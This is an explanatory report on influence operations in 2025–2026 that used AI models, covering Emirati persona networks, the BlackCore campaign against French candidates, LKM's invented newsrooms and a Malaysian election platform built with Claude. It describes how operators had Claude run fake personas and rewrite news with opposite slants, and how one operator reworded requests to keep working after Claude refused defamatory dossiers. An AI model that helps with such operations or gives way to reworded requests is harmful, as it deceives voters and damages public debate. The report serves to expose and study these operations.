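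Most of the faces The Daily Beast traced were stolen, but a handful appeared to be AI-generated. A large portrait of "Joseph Labba" had an unnaturally smooth ear and three teeth where there should have been four, and a dentist the reporters consulted agreed that the mouth looked wrong. AI played a small part in the operation, since most of the work was writing articles that editors would accept and inventing careers for the personas that editors would not check.

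None of the writers' Twitter accounts had more than a few dozen followers, so counting followers would miss almost all of the operation's reach. The co-founder of Students for Trump shared one article with nearly a million followers, and a French senator praised another article. That would arguably put the operation in Category Five of the Breakout Scale.

The evidence links the writers to one another. Most of them contributed to two websites, The Arab Eye and Persia Now, which were registered on the same day and shared an internet address and a Google Analytics account. Twitter suspended 16 accounts without attributing them to a state. The operation clearly favoured the UAE, but The Daily Beast did not establish who ran it or paid for it.

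Several publications deleted the articles. Human Events, an American conservative outlet, kept its article and adopted the argument as its own, because its editors had found no factual errors and still agreed with the thesis. The deception, however, was about who the author was, and readers of an article attacking Qatar had no way to find out what interest "Joyce Toledano" had in the matter.

### Emirati commentators, 2025

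Jones, who first noticed the invented columnists, published an investigation of a different group in December 2025. He teaches at Northwestern University in Qatar, the country that many of these networks attacked. The group consists mostly of real people, young Emirati commentators who speak at Western universities and conferences and warn about the Muslim Brotherhood. He argues in Middle East Eye's *The rise of the Emirati dis-influencers* that they present themselves as independent but belong to one coordinated media operation.

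Much of his evidence concerns timing. At least seven of the X accounts were created in December 2024, and five news-like websites that publish or promote the group were registered in October and November 2024. The commentators often film in what looks like the same studio, with the same black-and-silver globe, and they travelled together to events on three continents. This is good evidence of organisation, and others can check the account and website dates. It is weaker evidence of deception, because a public relations agency with several openly acknowledged clients could produce a similar pattern.

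At least eight members of the group published books between July and September 2025, all through the same publisher. Jones thinks AI wrote them, pointing to formulaic structures, too many dashes and an almost complete lack of sources. These traits are unreliable evidence, because people also write formulaic books without sources. The publication of so many books by one publisher in three months is stronger evidence, though a team of human ghostwriters could also have produced them. Jones thinks the books are meant to make search engines and AI systems treat the commentators as published authors.

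The websites more closely resemble the persona networks described earlier. In May 2025 one of them, The Washington Eye, published a supposed scoop claiming that Libya's prime minister had paid Turkey $400 million. Jones found that the named authors appeared to be fictional. After Libyan media denied the story, the article disappeared from the site, but the post about it stayed up on X.

Jones calls the network "Emirati-aligned" and describes the funding of its travel, production and promotion as opaque, although Middle East Eye's introduction to his column calls the network the UAE's own. His longer account, *Amjad Taha, Muslim Brotherhood Maxxing and the Emirati Dysinfluencer Factory*, reports that the commentator Amjad Taha and his company Crestnux Media advertised several of the people and websites involved. That would show who promoted them, but not necessarily who funded them. The Middle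 East Eye column includes no response from any of the commentators. Jones returned to the subject in Bridge Initiative's *Unpacking Islamophobia with Marc Owen Jones* (2026), an interview about the spread of anti-Muslim content online.

### S2T's synthetic accounts

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a surveillance product for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. Anthropic found that the user worked for, or on behalf of, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean vendor. Forbidden Stories had described the company's brochure in 2023.

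The product sorted people into groups such as clergy, soldiers, young people and emigrants, and labelled members of the diaspora as supporters or opponents of their government. It then wrote briefings in formal Arabic, styled like government reports, that broke down public sentiment by Gulf nationality and recommended counternarratives. Largely because of this, Anthropic thinks the customers were probably in the Gulf, but it doesn't name any customer or contract.

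Anthropic also found more than 255 synthetic social media accounts, which it interprets as a stockpile for later use. The user had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for personas on both sides of Iranian politics. Such personas could help someone get into private groups, one of the services listed in the 2023 brochure. For that purpose, they would need to be believable rather than popular.

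However, a note attached to Anthropic's list of the accounts describes them as handles "seeded into the synthetic training corpus", or invented data for developing the software. Some or all of the 255 accounts may therefore never have existed on any platform. Anthropic did not find that anyone had used them, and it caught the project at the pilot stage. If the product was for Gulf customers, they would have paid for a tool built elsewhere, and there would be no influence operation yet to attribute.

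### A Russian network that favoured the UAE

One of the networks in Meta's August 2026 report supported the governments of the UAE and Azerbaijan, but Meta attributed it to people in Russia. It consisted of 16 Facebook accounts, 24 Pages and a Group, with about 64,600 followers and $27,600 in advertising. In its summary, Meta mentions invented local personas and fake opinion-research Pages but does not say how the network used AI.

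Some of the operators had earlier been suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory" that closed in 2023. Much of the network's other work fits Russian state interests. It criticised the governments of Ukraine and Moldova and promoted the government of the Central African Republic, where Russian forces operate. In Libya, its fake news agencies attacked Italy and the International Criminal Court.

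The network's Emirati material included original videos intended to influence court proceedings in the UAE and Azerbaijan over an Interpol extradition request. Meta does not identify the person in the case or say who wanted the videos. A private client facing extradition would have an obvious motive, and praise for the two governments deciding the case could have been part of the same job. The Russian state might also have had an interest in the outcome. Either would account for the pro-Emirati posts without any Emirati involvement, and Meta reports no evidence of any. Praise for the UAE can be one of several jobs a network takes on, as it was for a commercial service that promoted Emirati business narratives in 2025.

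## BlackCore and the French municipal elections of March 2026

In February 2026, ahead of France's municipal elections on 15 and 22 March, someone set up websites attacking mayoral candidates from France Unbowed (La France insoumise, or LFI), a left-wing party that supports the Palestinian cause. French investigators later linked the campaign to BlackCore, an obscure and apparently Israeli company that sold online influence to governments and political campaigns. The investigators have published far more technical evidence than Anthropic did in its Emirati case, but they still don't know who paid for the campaign, or whether anyone did.

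### Three candidates and an invented quarrel

On a site called "Le Blog de Sophie", a woman who claimed to be a former aide to Sébastien Delogu, the candidate in Marseille, accused him of rape. In a video, she sat with her back to the camera and spoke in an altered voice. Someone put up leaflets in Marseille with a QR code that led to the blog. Viginum, the French government's agency against foreign digital interference, worked out where five of the leaflets were. A second site published a letter in Delogu's name, offering a calendar of photos of him, some nude, to raise money for Gaza.

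In Toulouse, the operators accused François Piquemal of child abuse, violence and support for terrorism by Hamas. They impersonated Enfance et Partage, a real child protection charity, on Facebook. Their page repeated the charity's posts for a week, then announced a supposed criminal investigation into Piquemal. The page had 1,900 followers, all apparently fake, and its posts got no reactions. In Roubaix, two Facebook pages attacked David Guiraud, mainly for his pro-Palestinian views.

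The operators also faked both sides of a political quarrel. They presented "L'Alternative 2026" as a voting guide for Muslims. It listed 108 left-wing candidates, most from LFI or backed by it, alongside demands such as a religious legal system. Other accounts welcomed the guide in the name of Forsane Alizza, a real Islamist group of about 15 people active from 2010 to 2012. A fictitious Catholic nationalist movement then warned the public about the guide. The operators paid a press-release service to place an article promoting it on sites including that of the Associated Press, but Viginum found only five social media posts that shared it.

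Two of the sites used images made with Google's Gemini, and many of the fake accounts had AI-generated profile photos. Viginum does not say whether "Sophie" was an actress or an AI-generated persona.

Piquemal also complained of hostile adverts in the local newspaper La Dépêche du Midi. According to Euronews (2026), they appeared online for about four hours, during the legally required pause in campaigning before the second round. The newspaper said it would take legal action against those responsible. Viginum's technical report does not mention the adverts, so no published technical evidence connects them to the websites.

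### From a warning in March to a name in May

Le Monde revealed part of the campaign on 9 March, six days before the first round. Viginum described the campaign that month as foreign digital interference with "limited" reach, and most of the central accounts quickly disappeared. The authorities counted four foreign operations against the elections. Anne-Sophie Dhiver told IRIS (2026), a French research institute, that known pro-Russian groups had run two of them.

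Of the three candidates, Guiraud won in Roubaix, Piquemal narrowly lost the run-off in Toulouse, and Delogu withdrew after the first round in Marseille to avoid splitting the left-wing vote.

On 13 May, Reuters reported that French officials suspected BlackCore of interfering in the elections. The company had described itself online as "an elite influence, cyber, and technology company" (Stargardter and Satter, 2026, *Exclusive-France probes whether Israeli firm BlackCore interfered in local elections, sources say*). Its website and LinkedIn page went offline after Reuters sent questions. According to Spill's *Attack on our democracy*, the French newspaper Libération and the Israeli newspaper Haaretz then found tools for online influence campaigns on a server that had hosted part of BlackCore's website.

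In parliament on 20 May, Piquemal accused the government of censoring and shelving the official report on the interference, according to Mediacités' *L'État renâclerait à faire la lumière sur les ingérences israéliennes* (2026). The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called the matter "extremely grave" and promised to publish the full report, according to Štandard's *France Opens Inquiry into Election Interference* (2026).

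Viginum published its technical report on 11 June. At a press conference that day, the agency's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, said that technical work had led it to BlackCore. He added that operations in Angola, Togo, Scotland and New York appeared to have used the same methods, as Stargardter (2026) reported for Reuters. Viginum calls this combination of methods, sites and accounts "Rokh Solis".

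### The traces that connect the sites and accounts

Viginum has high confidence that the four main websites belong together. The operators registered them between 9 and 19 February and built them with the same WordPress template. Two of the sites, "Le Blog de Sophie" and "L'Alternative 2026", had the same registration date and internet address. Hidden data in images on three of the sites contained the same author's name. Many unrelated sites use the same template or share an address, so these details are more persuasive together than separately. One operator also seems to have uploaded a screenshot of their desktop to "Le Blog de Sophie" by mistake, which revealed some of the tools in use and a date format unusual in France.

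The behaviour of the accounts connected the sites to the social media pages:

- **Timing.** Just after midnight on 6 March, at least 21 fake accounts posted the same link to the anti-Piquemal site under a post on his official Facebook page, all within about a minute.
- **Shared commenters.** Viginum found 138 users behind 338 comments on three of the Facebook pages. Of these users, 48 had commented on at least two of the pages, although one page attacked a candidate in Toulouse and the other two attacked one in Marseille.
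- **Followers made in bulk.** On 5 March the blog's X account had 416 followers, of which 403 dated from the previous day. Three days later, probably after X suspended most of them, it had 13.
- **Earlier names.** A Facebook account called "Manon Berger", which had joined several French political groups in September 2025, later became "Forsane Alizza".

The operators had prepared some accounts well before the election. Of 39 fake accounts that Viginum examined, 23 had joined the same right-wing Facebook group on 7 September 2025. In October, 39 other fake accounts with Vietnamese names posted links to a Forsane Alizza website under a post by a lawmaker from the far-right National Rally. Days earlier, National Rally politicians and staff had received threatening WhatsApp messages signed "Forsane Alizza".

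### The legal test for foreign interference

French law sets four conditions for foreign digital interference, according to a record from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament:

1. The claims are clearly inaccurate or misleading.
2. Someone spreads them online artificially or automatically, on a massive scale and deliberately.
3. A foreign state or a foreign non-state body is involved, directly or indirectly.
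4. The operation could harm the fundamental interests of the nation.

Viginum's report finds that the campaign met all four conditions. For the third, it cites three clues: Hebrew characters in the names of image files on "L'Alternative 2026", a design account that appeared to be in Israel, and the TikTok account of the invented Catholic movement, which also appeared to be in Israel. The TikTok account had about 112,500 followers and, until June 2025, had posted anti-Muslim videos in English, apparently under the name "Ireland Real News". Each clue would be fairly easy to fake, but together they make a foreign operator likely.

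The operation fits the second condition less clearly, because Viginum repeatedly says that few people saw the material. Viginum must therefore be judging scale by the effort to spread the claims rather than by the size of the audience. None of the conditions requires investigators to show that the operation changed any votes or to identify who ordered it.

### How strong the link to BlackCore is

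The evidence connecting the French accounts to BlackCore is less direct than the evidence connecting them to each other. Viginum does not report finding any of the French websites on a BlackCore server, and much of its case relies instead on evidence related to Angola.

Viginum found 48 fake accounts that promoted Angola's government and ruling party. One had previously used a French name. Some had commented in French under official Angolan posts, which suggests that an operator forgot to change the language. Two accounts from the French network had liked posts by the pro-Angolan accounts. BlackCore's website had a page about training for the Angolan government in February 2026.

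BlackCore's advertised methods also match those used in France, where someone had placed fake accounts in Facebook groups. On a demonstration page, BlackCore claimed to have 1,600 fake accounts across Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and it offered to place them in Facebook groups. Viginum found related tools through a server that hosted another BlackCore page. One used a language model to find Facebook groups on a chosen subject, and another apparently managed invented personas.

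Viginum concludes that an Israeli company was "probably" behind the campaign, but says it is not yet confident enough to identify the company or its exact role. News coverage was often less careful. TRT World's *Israeli firm BlackCore meddled in New York, Scotland, Angola, Togo elections* presents a suspicion as fact in its headline, and adds elections in Angola and Togo that Viginum's report does not mention.

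Reuters had found separate evidence linking BlackCore to the French campaign. Stargardter and Satter saw documents in which BlackCore claimed credit for a 14-week operation on behalf of an African government. When asked about that operation, Meta said the network behind it was tied to the French campaign. This is probably the strongest public evidence against BlackCore, because Meta could examine the accounts directly. But it still depends on documents from one unnamed person, and BlackCore had reason to exaggerate its work to attract clients.

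### The network that Meta removed

In its August 2026 report, Meta said it had removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts run from Israel. About 32,500 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and about 248,000 followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. These follower counts cover audiences in eight countries and may include the network's own fake accounts, so they don't show how many French voters saw the network's posts.

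The network spent only about $100 on advertising and relied on what its operators called the "Mother-Child" method. They built main accounts, presumably the "mothers", that posed as local news outlets, religious organisations or activists. They then connected groups of automated accounts to an AI company's model through an API. Whenever a main account posted, the automated accounts replied with comments written by the model. The operators hoped this activity would lead the platform to show the post to more people. The comments varied in wording, but their timing could still expose the accounts.

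Meta does not name BlackCore in its report, although Meta and OpenAI named a similar firm, the Israeli company STOIC, in 2024. The August case study almost certainly concerns the network that Meta discussed with Reuters in May, which also came from Israel and targeted the French elections. This is an inference from Meta's statement to Reuters and the overlap in targets.

| Target | Viginum | Meta |
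|---|---|---|
| France | Attacks on three LFI candidates and an invented quarrel about Islam | Criticism of candidates and claims of "Islamization" |
| Angola | 48 accounts promoting the government and ruling party | Anti-government messages |
| Togo and Gabon | Orders for AI-generated videos, apparently for audiences there | Partisan content |
| United Kingdom | About 1,400 comments from at least 256 accounts, mostly aimed at Scotland's first minister and his party | Anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim campaigns |
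| New York | A few accounts that joined local groups, two of which shared posts by the mayoral candidate Andrew Cuomo | A small group of automated accounts aimed at the mayoral campaign |
| Iran and Australia | Nothing reported | Anti-government messages in Iran, anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim ones in Australia |

The main disagreement concerns Angola, where the operators may have worked on both sides, as they did in their invented French quarrel. Viginum lists Facebook groups that the accounts joined, including several for the ruling party and one supporting an opposition politician, Abel Chivukuvuku, for president. Meta and Viginum may also have seen different accounts. Viginum describes six Facebook pages aimed at the French candidates alone, more than the four Pages that Meta removed from the whole network.

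The evidence from New York and Scotland shows activity but gives little indication of its purpose. Viginum does not say whether the comments to Scotland's first minister, John Swinney, supported or attacked him.

### No known client, owner or registration

Reuters found no mention of BlackCore in Israeli company records, and Viginum describes it as a "pseudo-company" that is apparently not registered in Israel. Someone registered its web address on 22 August 2025, about the time many of the fake X accounts changed their names. Viginum traced connections to several companies that legally exist, including Galacticos AI, whose name appeared on the persona tool. BlackCore could therefore be a trading name for one or more of them, but Viginum has not established who owned it or which people ran the French campaign.

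The client is also unknown. Brillant said investigators had not identified any sponsors, "if indeed they exist" (Geddes, *French agency links Israeli tech firm BlackCore to digital interference*). Meta thinks the network probably worked for several separate clients. Even if Angola's government was one of them, that would not explain who wanted to damage three candidates in France. The choice of targets suggests a client who objected to LFI's position on Gaza, but the client could equally be a domestic opponent of the party, or the operators could have acted on their own politics.

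BlackCore has not answered Reuters' questions. Israel's foreign ministry told Reuters it was not aware of the company, and Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said France had asked Israel to help find out who commissioned it.

Press reports have named two other organisations. Annahar's *Paris prosecutors probe alleged foreign interference in French municipal elections* (2026) mentions articles blaming Black Cube, an intelligence company in Tel Aviv, but quotes no response from it. Viginum's report does not mention Black Cube. Blast's *Comment Elnet a tenté d'étouffer des candidats LFI pendant les municipales* accuses ELNET, a pro-Israel organisation. Viginum found that nine of the last 13 followers of the "Sophie" account on X belonged to a fake network that reposted ELNET's material. However, anyone can make fake accounts repost an organisation's material, and Viginum presents no evidence that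 ELNET ordered or paid for the campaign.

### The French investigations

Paris prosecutors announced a criminal investigation on 27 May, drawing on material from existing inquiries in Marseille and Toulouse. The suspected offences include espionage, using false news to distort an election, and promoting terrorism online. The prosecutors explained that foreign interference in criminal law means action by a foreign state, and that nobody had reported suspecting this (Stargardter, 2026, *Paris prosecutors probe alleged foreign smear campaigns in local elections*). Viginum's definition also covers foreign companies, so the agency could find foreign interference where prosecutors might not. If a private client hired BlackCore, prosecutors would have to rely on other offences.

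No outcome of the criminal investigation is public. Piquemal has separately asked the courts to annul the Toulouse election, and *Municipales 2026, François Piquemal saisit le Conseil d'État* (Cérez, 2026) reported on 18 November 2026 that he had taken the case to France's highest administrative court. French election judges generally consider whether misconduct could have changed the result, so the narrow margin helps his case, but Viginum's finding that few people saw the material weakens it.

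## Firms that sell persona networks in France, Turkey and elsewhere

BlackCore was a newcomer to the trade in fake accounts, which agencies were selling long before language models could write for them. In Forbidden Stories' *Changing the course of elections is the primary mission of influence agencies*, a former insider under the pseudonym "Edouard" describes the work of a digital communication agency where he was a project manager for more than ten years. The agency openly managed election campaigns and monitored social media. It also secretly edited Wikipedia pages, placed articles in reputable media and created fake accounts to promote clients or discredit their opponents.

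Anthropic has reported three commercial services that used Claude for similar work. It did not name the first, from 2025. In 2026 it traced the other two to a French advertising agency and a technology company in Istanbul. Almost everything known about how the services worked comes from Anthropic. News outlets in countries including Brazil and Denmark mostly repeated its findings on the 2026 cases. The coverage added new information only about the Istanbul company's denial and the Malaysian government's response.

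### A model that chose when to comment

The first service ran more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X for paying clients, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1054* dates the service's detection to March 2025, a month before Anthropic published the case.

The operator gave each account a persona with its own political views. Claude then looked at other users' posts and decided whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore them. Claude wrote the comments in the appropriate language. It also wrote instructions for image-generation tools and evaluated the pictures they produced. Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* adds that the personas had instructions to answer accusations of being bots with humour or sarcasm.

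Anthropic considered the model's role in choosing the accounts' actions the most novel part of the case. Operators had already used language models to write posts, but this one also let the model handle the small decisions that make an account look like a person, including when to stay silent. The automated accounts in the Israeli "Mother-Child" network were cruder, because they replied whenever a main account posted.

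Anthropic found that the personas had "engaged with" tens of thousands of real accounts. A persona can engage with an account by liking a post, so the figure doesn't measure how many people paid attention. None of the content went viral. The operator seems to have wanted gradual influence, because the personas promoted moderate political views and stayed active over a long period.

The service had clients in several countries, but none in the United States. Its themes included business in the UAE, European regulation, and politics in Kenya and Albania. Candid.Technology also lists Iranian interests as a theme and mentions at least four campaigns. This mix is good evidence that the service had several customers, because no single government or party would have an obvious reason to pay for all of it.

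Those customers are much harder to identify. Anthropic thought the political messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm a link to any state. Praise for the UAE as a place to do business could serve a government agency, a property developer, or a company that helps foreigners set up firms there.

Anthropic's summary of the case mentions no refusals by Claude. Anthropic banned the account without naming the person or company behind it, so there is no reply from the operator, and outsiders cannot check Anthropic's version of events.

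### LKM's 70 invented newsrooms

The second service specialised in invented news sites. Anthropic found about 70 of them and traced them to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the material to make it look popular. Many of the commenting accounts had AI-generated profile photos.

The sites published at least 8,913 articles, roughly 127 per site, in about 20 languages. They targeted readers on six continents, especially in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC).

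The operator relied on a standard procedure to publish on this scale. The operator prompted Claude for articles of an exact length, formatted as web pages, in a fixed structure that other software could process. Each article had to contain three or four links to other pages on the same site, which helps a site rank higher in search results. The sites published the articles under the names of invented journalists. These personas needed little more than a name, because their purpose was to make each site appear to have its own staff.

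Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case either. Rewriting a news story for a particular group of readers is a normal editing task, and a single prompt would not show that the customer ran 70 sites under invented names.

### One story, two opposite slants

Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch. Others were reports by real journalists that the operator had Claude rewrite for a particular country and political leaning. The operator then had the same report rewritten with the opposite leaning for a different audience.

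Anthropic doesn't publish a matched pair of versions of the same story, but a hypothetical example shows how this could work. A news agency reports that a government will raise the tax on petrol. On a site for conservative readers, this becomes a story about families who can't afford to drive to work, and on a site for left-wing readers, one about a government finally acting on pollution. Both versions could keep every fact in the original, so a fact-checker who read only one might find nothing wrong. The deception would be in the fake newsroom and the hidden decision to sell both sides of the argument.

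The operator also added political angles to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context.

Anthropic concludes that the network changed its politics depending on who was paying. That is plausible, since a campaign for one cause would be unlikely to pay for articles against it. But Anthropic could not identify any of the customers with certainty, so its conclusion rests on the content and on LKM's line of business.

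The network could also have been run partly to make money from search traffic. An advertising agency can sell advertisements or links on sites that rank well in search results, and political news attracts readers on every side. This would fit the standard links and the opposing slants, but it explains less well why the network took such an interest in the war in eastern Congo.

### Three minutes on 11 September 2025

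On 11 September 2025, the network's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The operator had adjusted the tone for readers in different regions, and many X accounts shared the links at the same time.

Genuine newspapers often publish the same news agency story at the same time, but they normally credit the agency. These sites presented the articles as the work of separate newsrooms. Separate reporters could not have written nearly identical articles within three minutes by chance, so the timing and wording together were strong evidence of a single publisher.

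Technical evidence supported the same conclusion. The web addresses were registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and most of the commenting accounts dated from June and July of that year. All the sites ran on shared infrastructure, with a single installation of the publishing software. Anthropic used this to connect the roughly 70 sites to one Claude account.

The evidence for the last step, linking that account to LKM, is weaker. Anthropic names the company without explaining how it identified it. The name might have come from the Claude account's payment or registration details, which nobody outside Anthropic can check. LKM is not known to have replied publicly.

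The network probably failed to attract an audience on its own, although Anthropic writes that it disrupted the operation early, before it could build a real one. The report covers accounts that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network had at least eleven weeks after the Congo articles to find readers. Most of the content that Anthropic identified still drew little visible response, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale. The ban may have prevented the network from gaining an audience later.

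### Who might have paid LKM

The network's articles about the Democratic Republic of the Congo are the best clue to who may have hired it. Anthropic counted 318 of them, and they typically took the Congolese government's side on mineral deals and on Rwanda. M23, a rebel group that UN experts say Rwanda supports, captured Goma, the largest city in eastern Congo, in January 2025. Rwanda and Congo were also competing for influence over deals for the region's minerals.

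In the network's first weeks, most of the fake personas following its X accounts had ties to the DRC, and its Congolese news page was its most popular account. An X account calling itself a civilian "digital army" for Congo also followed several of the network's accounts.

Anthropic saw signs that at least one paying client may have had something to gain from the conflict, but found no evidence that any government directed the work. A mining investor or a wealthy supporter of the Congolese government would have had similar reasons to pay for it. The "digital army" is a poor clue because anyone can follow an account on X.

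The 318 articles about the DRC are less than 4 per cent of the total, though Anthropic calls this a heavy focus. Even if a Congolese client paid for all of them, more than 8,500 articles would remain unexplained. Some may have been written for other clients, and others may have been filler to make the sites look like ordinary news outlets.

Press coverage has not filled these gaps. PressAfrik's *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*, a story from the French broadcaster RFI, drew on Anthropic's report for its account of the African cases. Batista (2026) asked in the headline, *Manipulação política antes das eleições?*, whether the network had engaged in political manipulation before Brazil's elections. Brazil voted in October 2026, but Anthropic names the country only as one of the network's targets and links none of the articles to a Brazilian candidate or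 party.

### A political platform for Malaysia

The third service offered the widest range of tools. Anthropic removed an account that had used Claude to build and run a platform for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia. It found "clear links" to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that, according to Anthropic, sold access to the platform. The operator's documents advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The platform was presented to outsiders as a tool for defending against disinformation.

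The platform had four main parts:

- **Voter profiles.** The operator fed in census and election data, including millions of voter records, and used Claude to profile all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. The profiles concentrated on race, religion and royalty, three of the most sensitive subjects in Malaysian politics.
- **Fake accounts.** About 1,000 accounts on X inflated the figures for chosen targets. The operator made the accounts behave like ordinary users for a while before putting them to work, and tracked their results on dashboards built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.
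- **An invented news site.** "Malaysia Pulse", whose web address dates from 10 May 2026, copied genuine Malaysian journalism, had Claude rewrite it several times and published the result under invented names.
- **Dossiers.** The operator produced false intelligence files that made allegations against an opposition politician and civil society organisations.

The profiles alone would not be unusual, since political parties in many countries study constituencies with census data. They are more worrying alongside fake accounts and false allegations, because they could help someone decide which material to show which voters. Anthropic doesn't report where the voter records came from or whether anyone used the profiles to target real voters.

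Malaysia Pulse also republished articles from Russian and Chinese outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, and removed the signs that they came from state media. This doesn't show that Russia or China was a client, because state media publish many free articles in English that a site can copy to look active without contacting the publisher.

There is little sign that the platform reached real people. Its YouTube channel had only one video. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because it used several platforms but there was no evidence that it had spread into genuine communities.

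### What Claude refused to write

This is the only one of the three cases in which Anthropic reports refusals. Claude refused or partly refused several requests, including some after it identified one of the dossiers as material for political defamation. It also objected to wording that openly described a psychological operation.

After the refusals, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability. Anthropic doesn't publish the exchanges or explain how much of each dossier Claude eventually helped to write. Claude may have kept some of the worst allegations out, or may only have made them sound more respectable. Anthropic stopped the work on Claude by removing the account, which it found through its internal detection systems.

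Anthropic says in its overview of the case that the operator made up the allegations entirely, but in its key findings it reports only that Claude's research could not corroborate them. The second statement is weaker, because failing to find support for an allegation doesn't prove it false. Anthropic may have had other evidence that the operator invented the allegations, such as instructions to do so, but it has not published any.

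### A million views for the prime minister

The platform let a user set how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw one request for a million views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. The dashboard for another account recorded figures in the millions. Anthropic describes that account's owner only as a senior Malaysian government official, who may or may not be Anwar.

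Both sets of numbers are uncertain. A request for a million views doesn't show that the accounts delivered them. The dashboard figures came from the operator's own software, and Anthropic could not verify them. A seller also has a reason to show customers large numbers.

The request shows that someone using the platform wanted Anwar to look popular, but not that he ordered, paid for or knew about the views. The customer could have been a party worker, a businessman seeking favour or a supporter. Or the operator may have had no customer and inflated a famous politician's figures to demonstrate the product to potential buyers.

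The dossier against an opposition politician is some evidence that a client favoured the government, but an operator seeking government business would have had the same reason to prepare one. Bianet's *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude* (2026) opens by describing the whole operation as supporting the sitting prime minister. That may be right, but Anthropic's published evidence for this is mainly one request and one set of dossiers.

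Anthropic found that the operator had pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but found no evidence that it got one. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) reported that the attempt was unsuccessful, a slightly stronger claim than Anthropic's. The regulator could have rejected an offer, ignored it or never received it.

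### The company's denial

On 11 September, the day after Anthropic published its findings, BBS posted a statement in Turkish on LinkedIn denying any "involvement, knowledge, or approval" concerning the activities Anthropic described, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). BBS said it had begun an internal review into whether someone had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge. It suggested that people previously associated with the company might be responsible, and promised to file a criminal complaint once it had initial findings.

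This explanation is possible, since a former employee could have kept access to the company's systems or used its name to make a private project look more established. Anthropic has published technical indicators for the operation, including web addresses, server addresses and code repositories, but doesn't explain in its case study which of them link the operation to BBS or why it ruled out a misuse of the company's name. Payment records for the Claude account and contracts with customers would be better evidence either way.

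Malaysiakini also checked the Turkish Trade Registry Gazette, which lists two Turkish nationals as equal owners of BBS. This is one of the few details in the three cases that doesn't depend on Anthropic. It confirms that BBS exists and has identifiable owners, but not that it ran the platform. French investigators, by contrast, could find no registration for BlackCore.

### Malaysia's inquiry

The regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), also issued a denial on 11 September. It said that the matters Anthropic described were outside its functions and that it had taken no part in any such activities or dealings (Haizan, 2026, *Laporan Anthropic*). Anthropic had not accused the MCMC of buying anything, so the two accounts are compatible.

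The politician Azalina Othman Said asked who was behind the influence operation in Malaysia, who financed it and whose interests it served, according to Malaysiakini's *Azalina urges fair probe after Anthropic exposes Malaysia influence operation* (2026). The youth wing of the Malaysian Chinese Association, a political party, and the Barisan Nasional coalition called for a joint investigation and stronger laws before the next general election, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026).

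The inquiry has produced little. In mid-November the communications ministry told parliament that the MCMC was asking Anthropic for details to establish who was responsible. The government was also preparing an AI governance law (Vila Camino, 2026, *Malasia pide explicaciones a Anthropic por el presunto uso de su IA*). On 23 November the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, told parliament that the MCMC had made no further progress because Anthropic had not replied. A lawmaker complained that she had given the same answer on 11 November (Morden, 2026, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*).

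If Teo's account is accurate, Anthropic had still not answered the regulator's questions more than ten weeks after publishing its accusations. The company may have legal reasons not to give a customer's data to a foreign regulator without a formal request, but its side of the exchange is not public. Malaysia could pursue some leads without Anthropic by asking X about the fake accounts, asking the hosting companies who paid for the servers, and seeking help from the Turkish authorities.

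The MCMC is also an awkward choice of investigator because the operator had sought a contract with it and one of the platform's apparent beneficiaries leads the government that oversees it. The same ministry had dealt with a similar allegation a year earlier. In November 2025 Teo dismissed claims that a network of fake accounts was improving Anwar's image as unsubstantiated, according to The Vibes' *No evidence of fake social media accounts promoting PM, says Deputy Minister* (2025). Meta had reported no abnormal activity on Anwar's Facebook page, but that finding does not cover the accounts Anthropic later described, which were on X.

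## Invented experts and journalists: Russian and Iranian fronts

The invented journalists on LKM's 70 sites needed little more than a name, because few readers look up a reporter. Editors who receive an article from a stranger and researchers choosing what to cite are more careful. To convince people like these, several Russian and Iranian operators in 2025 and 2026 made fewer personas and gave them careers, publications and sometimes an employer.

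A front organisation gives an invented analyst a plausible reason to comment on NATO, but it is easier to check than an ordinary fake account because anyone can ask the experts listed on its website whether they have heard of it.

### The International Burke Institute

On 25 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Russia, that promoted the International Burke Institute. The institute's website dated from February 2025 and gave a street address in Israel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune (*OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*) that archived copies of the site show nothing published before October 2025.

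OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Some carried the wrong author's name. For example, a Migration Policy Institute article appeared under the name and photo of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. One of the article's real authors is Kate Hooper, so a person or a program probably confused the two. The site changed the byline after OpenAI published its findings.

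The list of experts included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, along with two scholars who had died before the institute existed. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whose real article was on the site, told Fortune she had no connection with the institute. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt found at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where Brandt works. None had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner.

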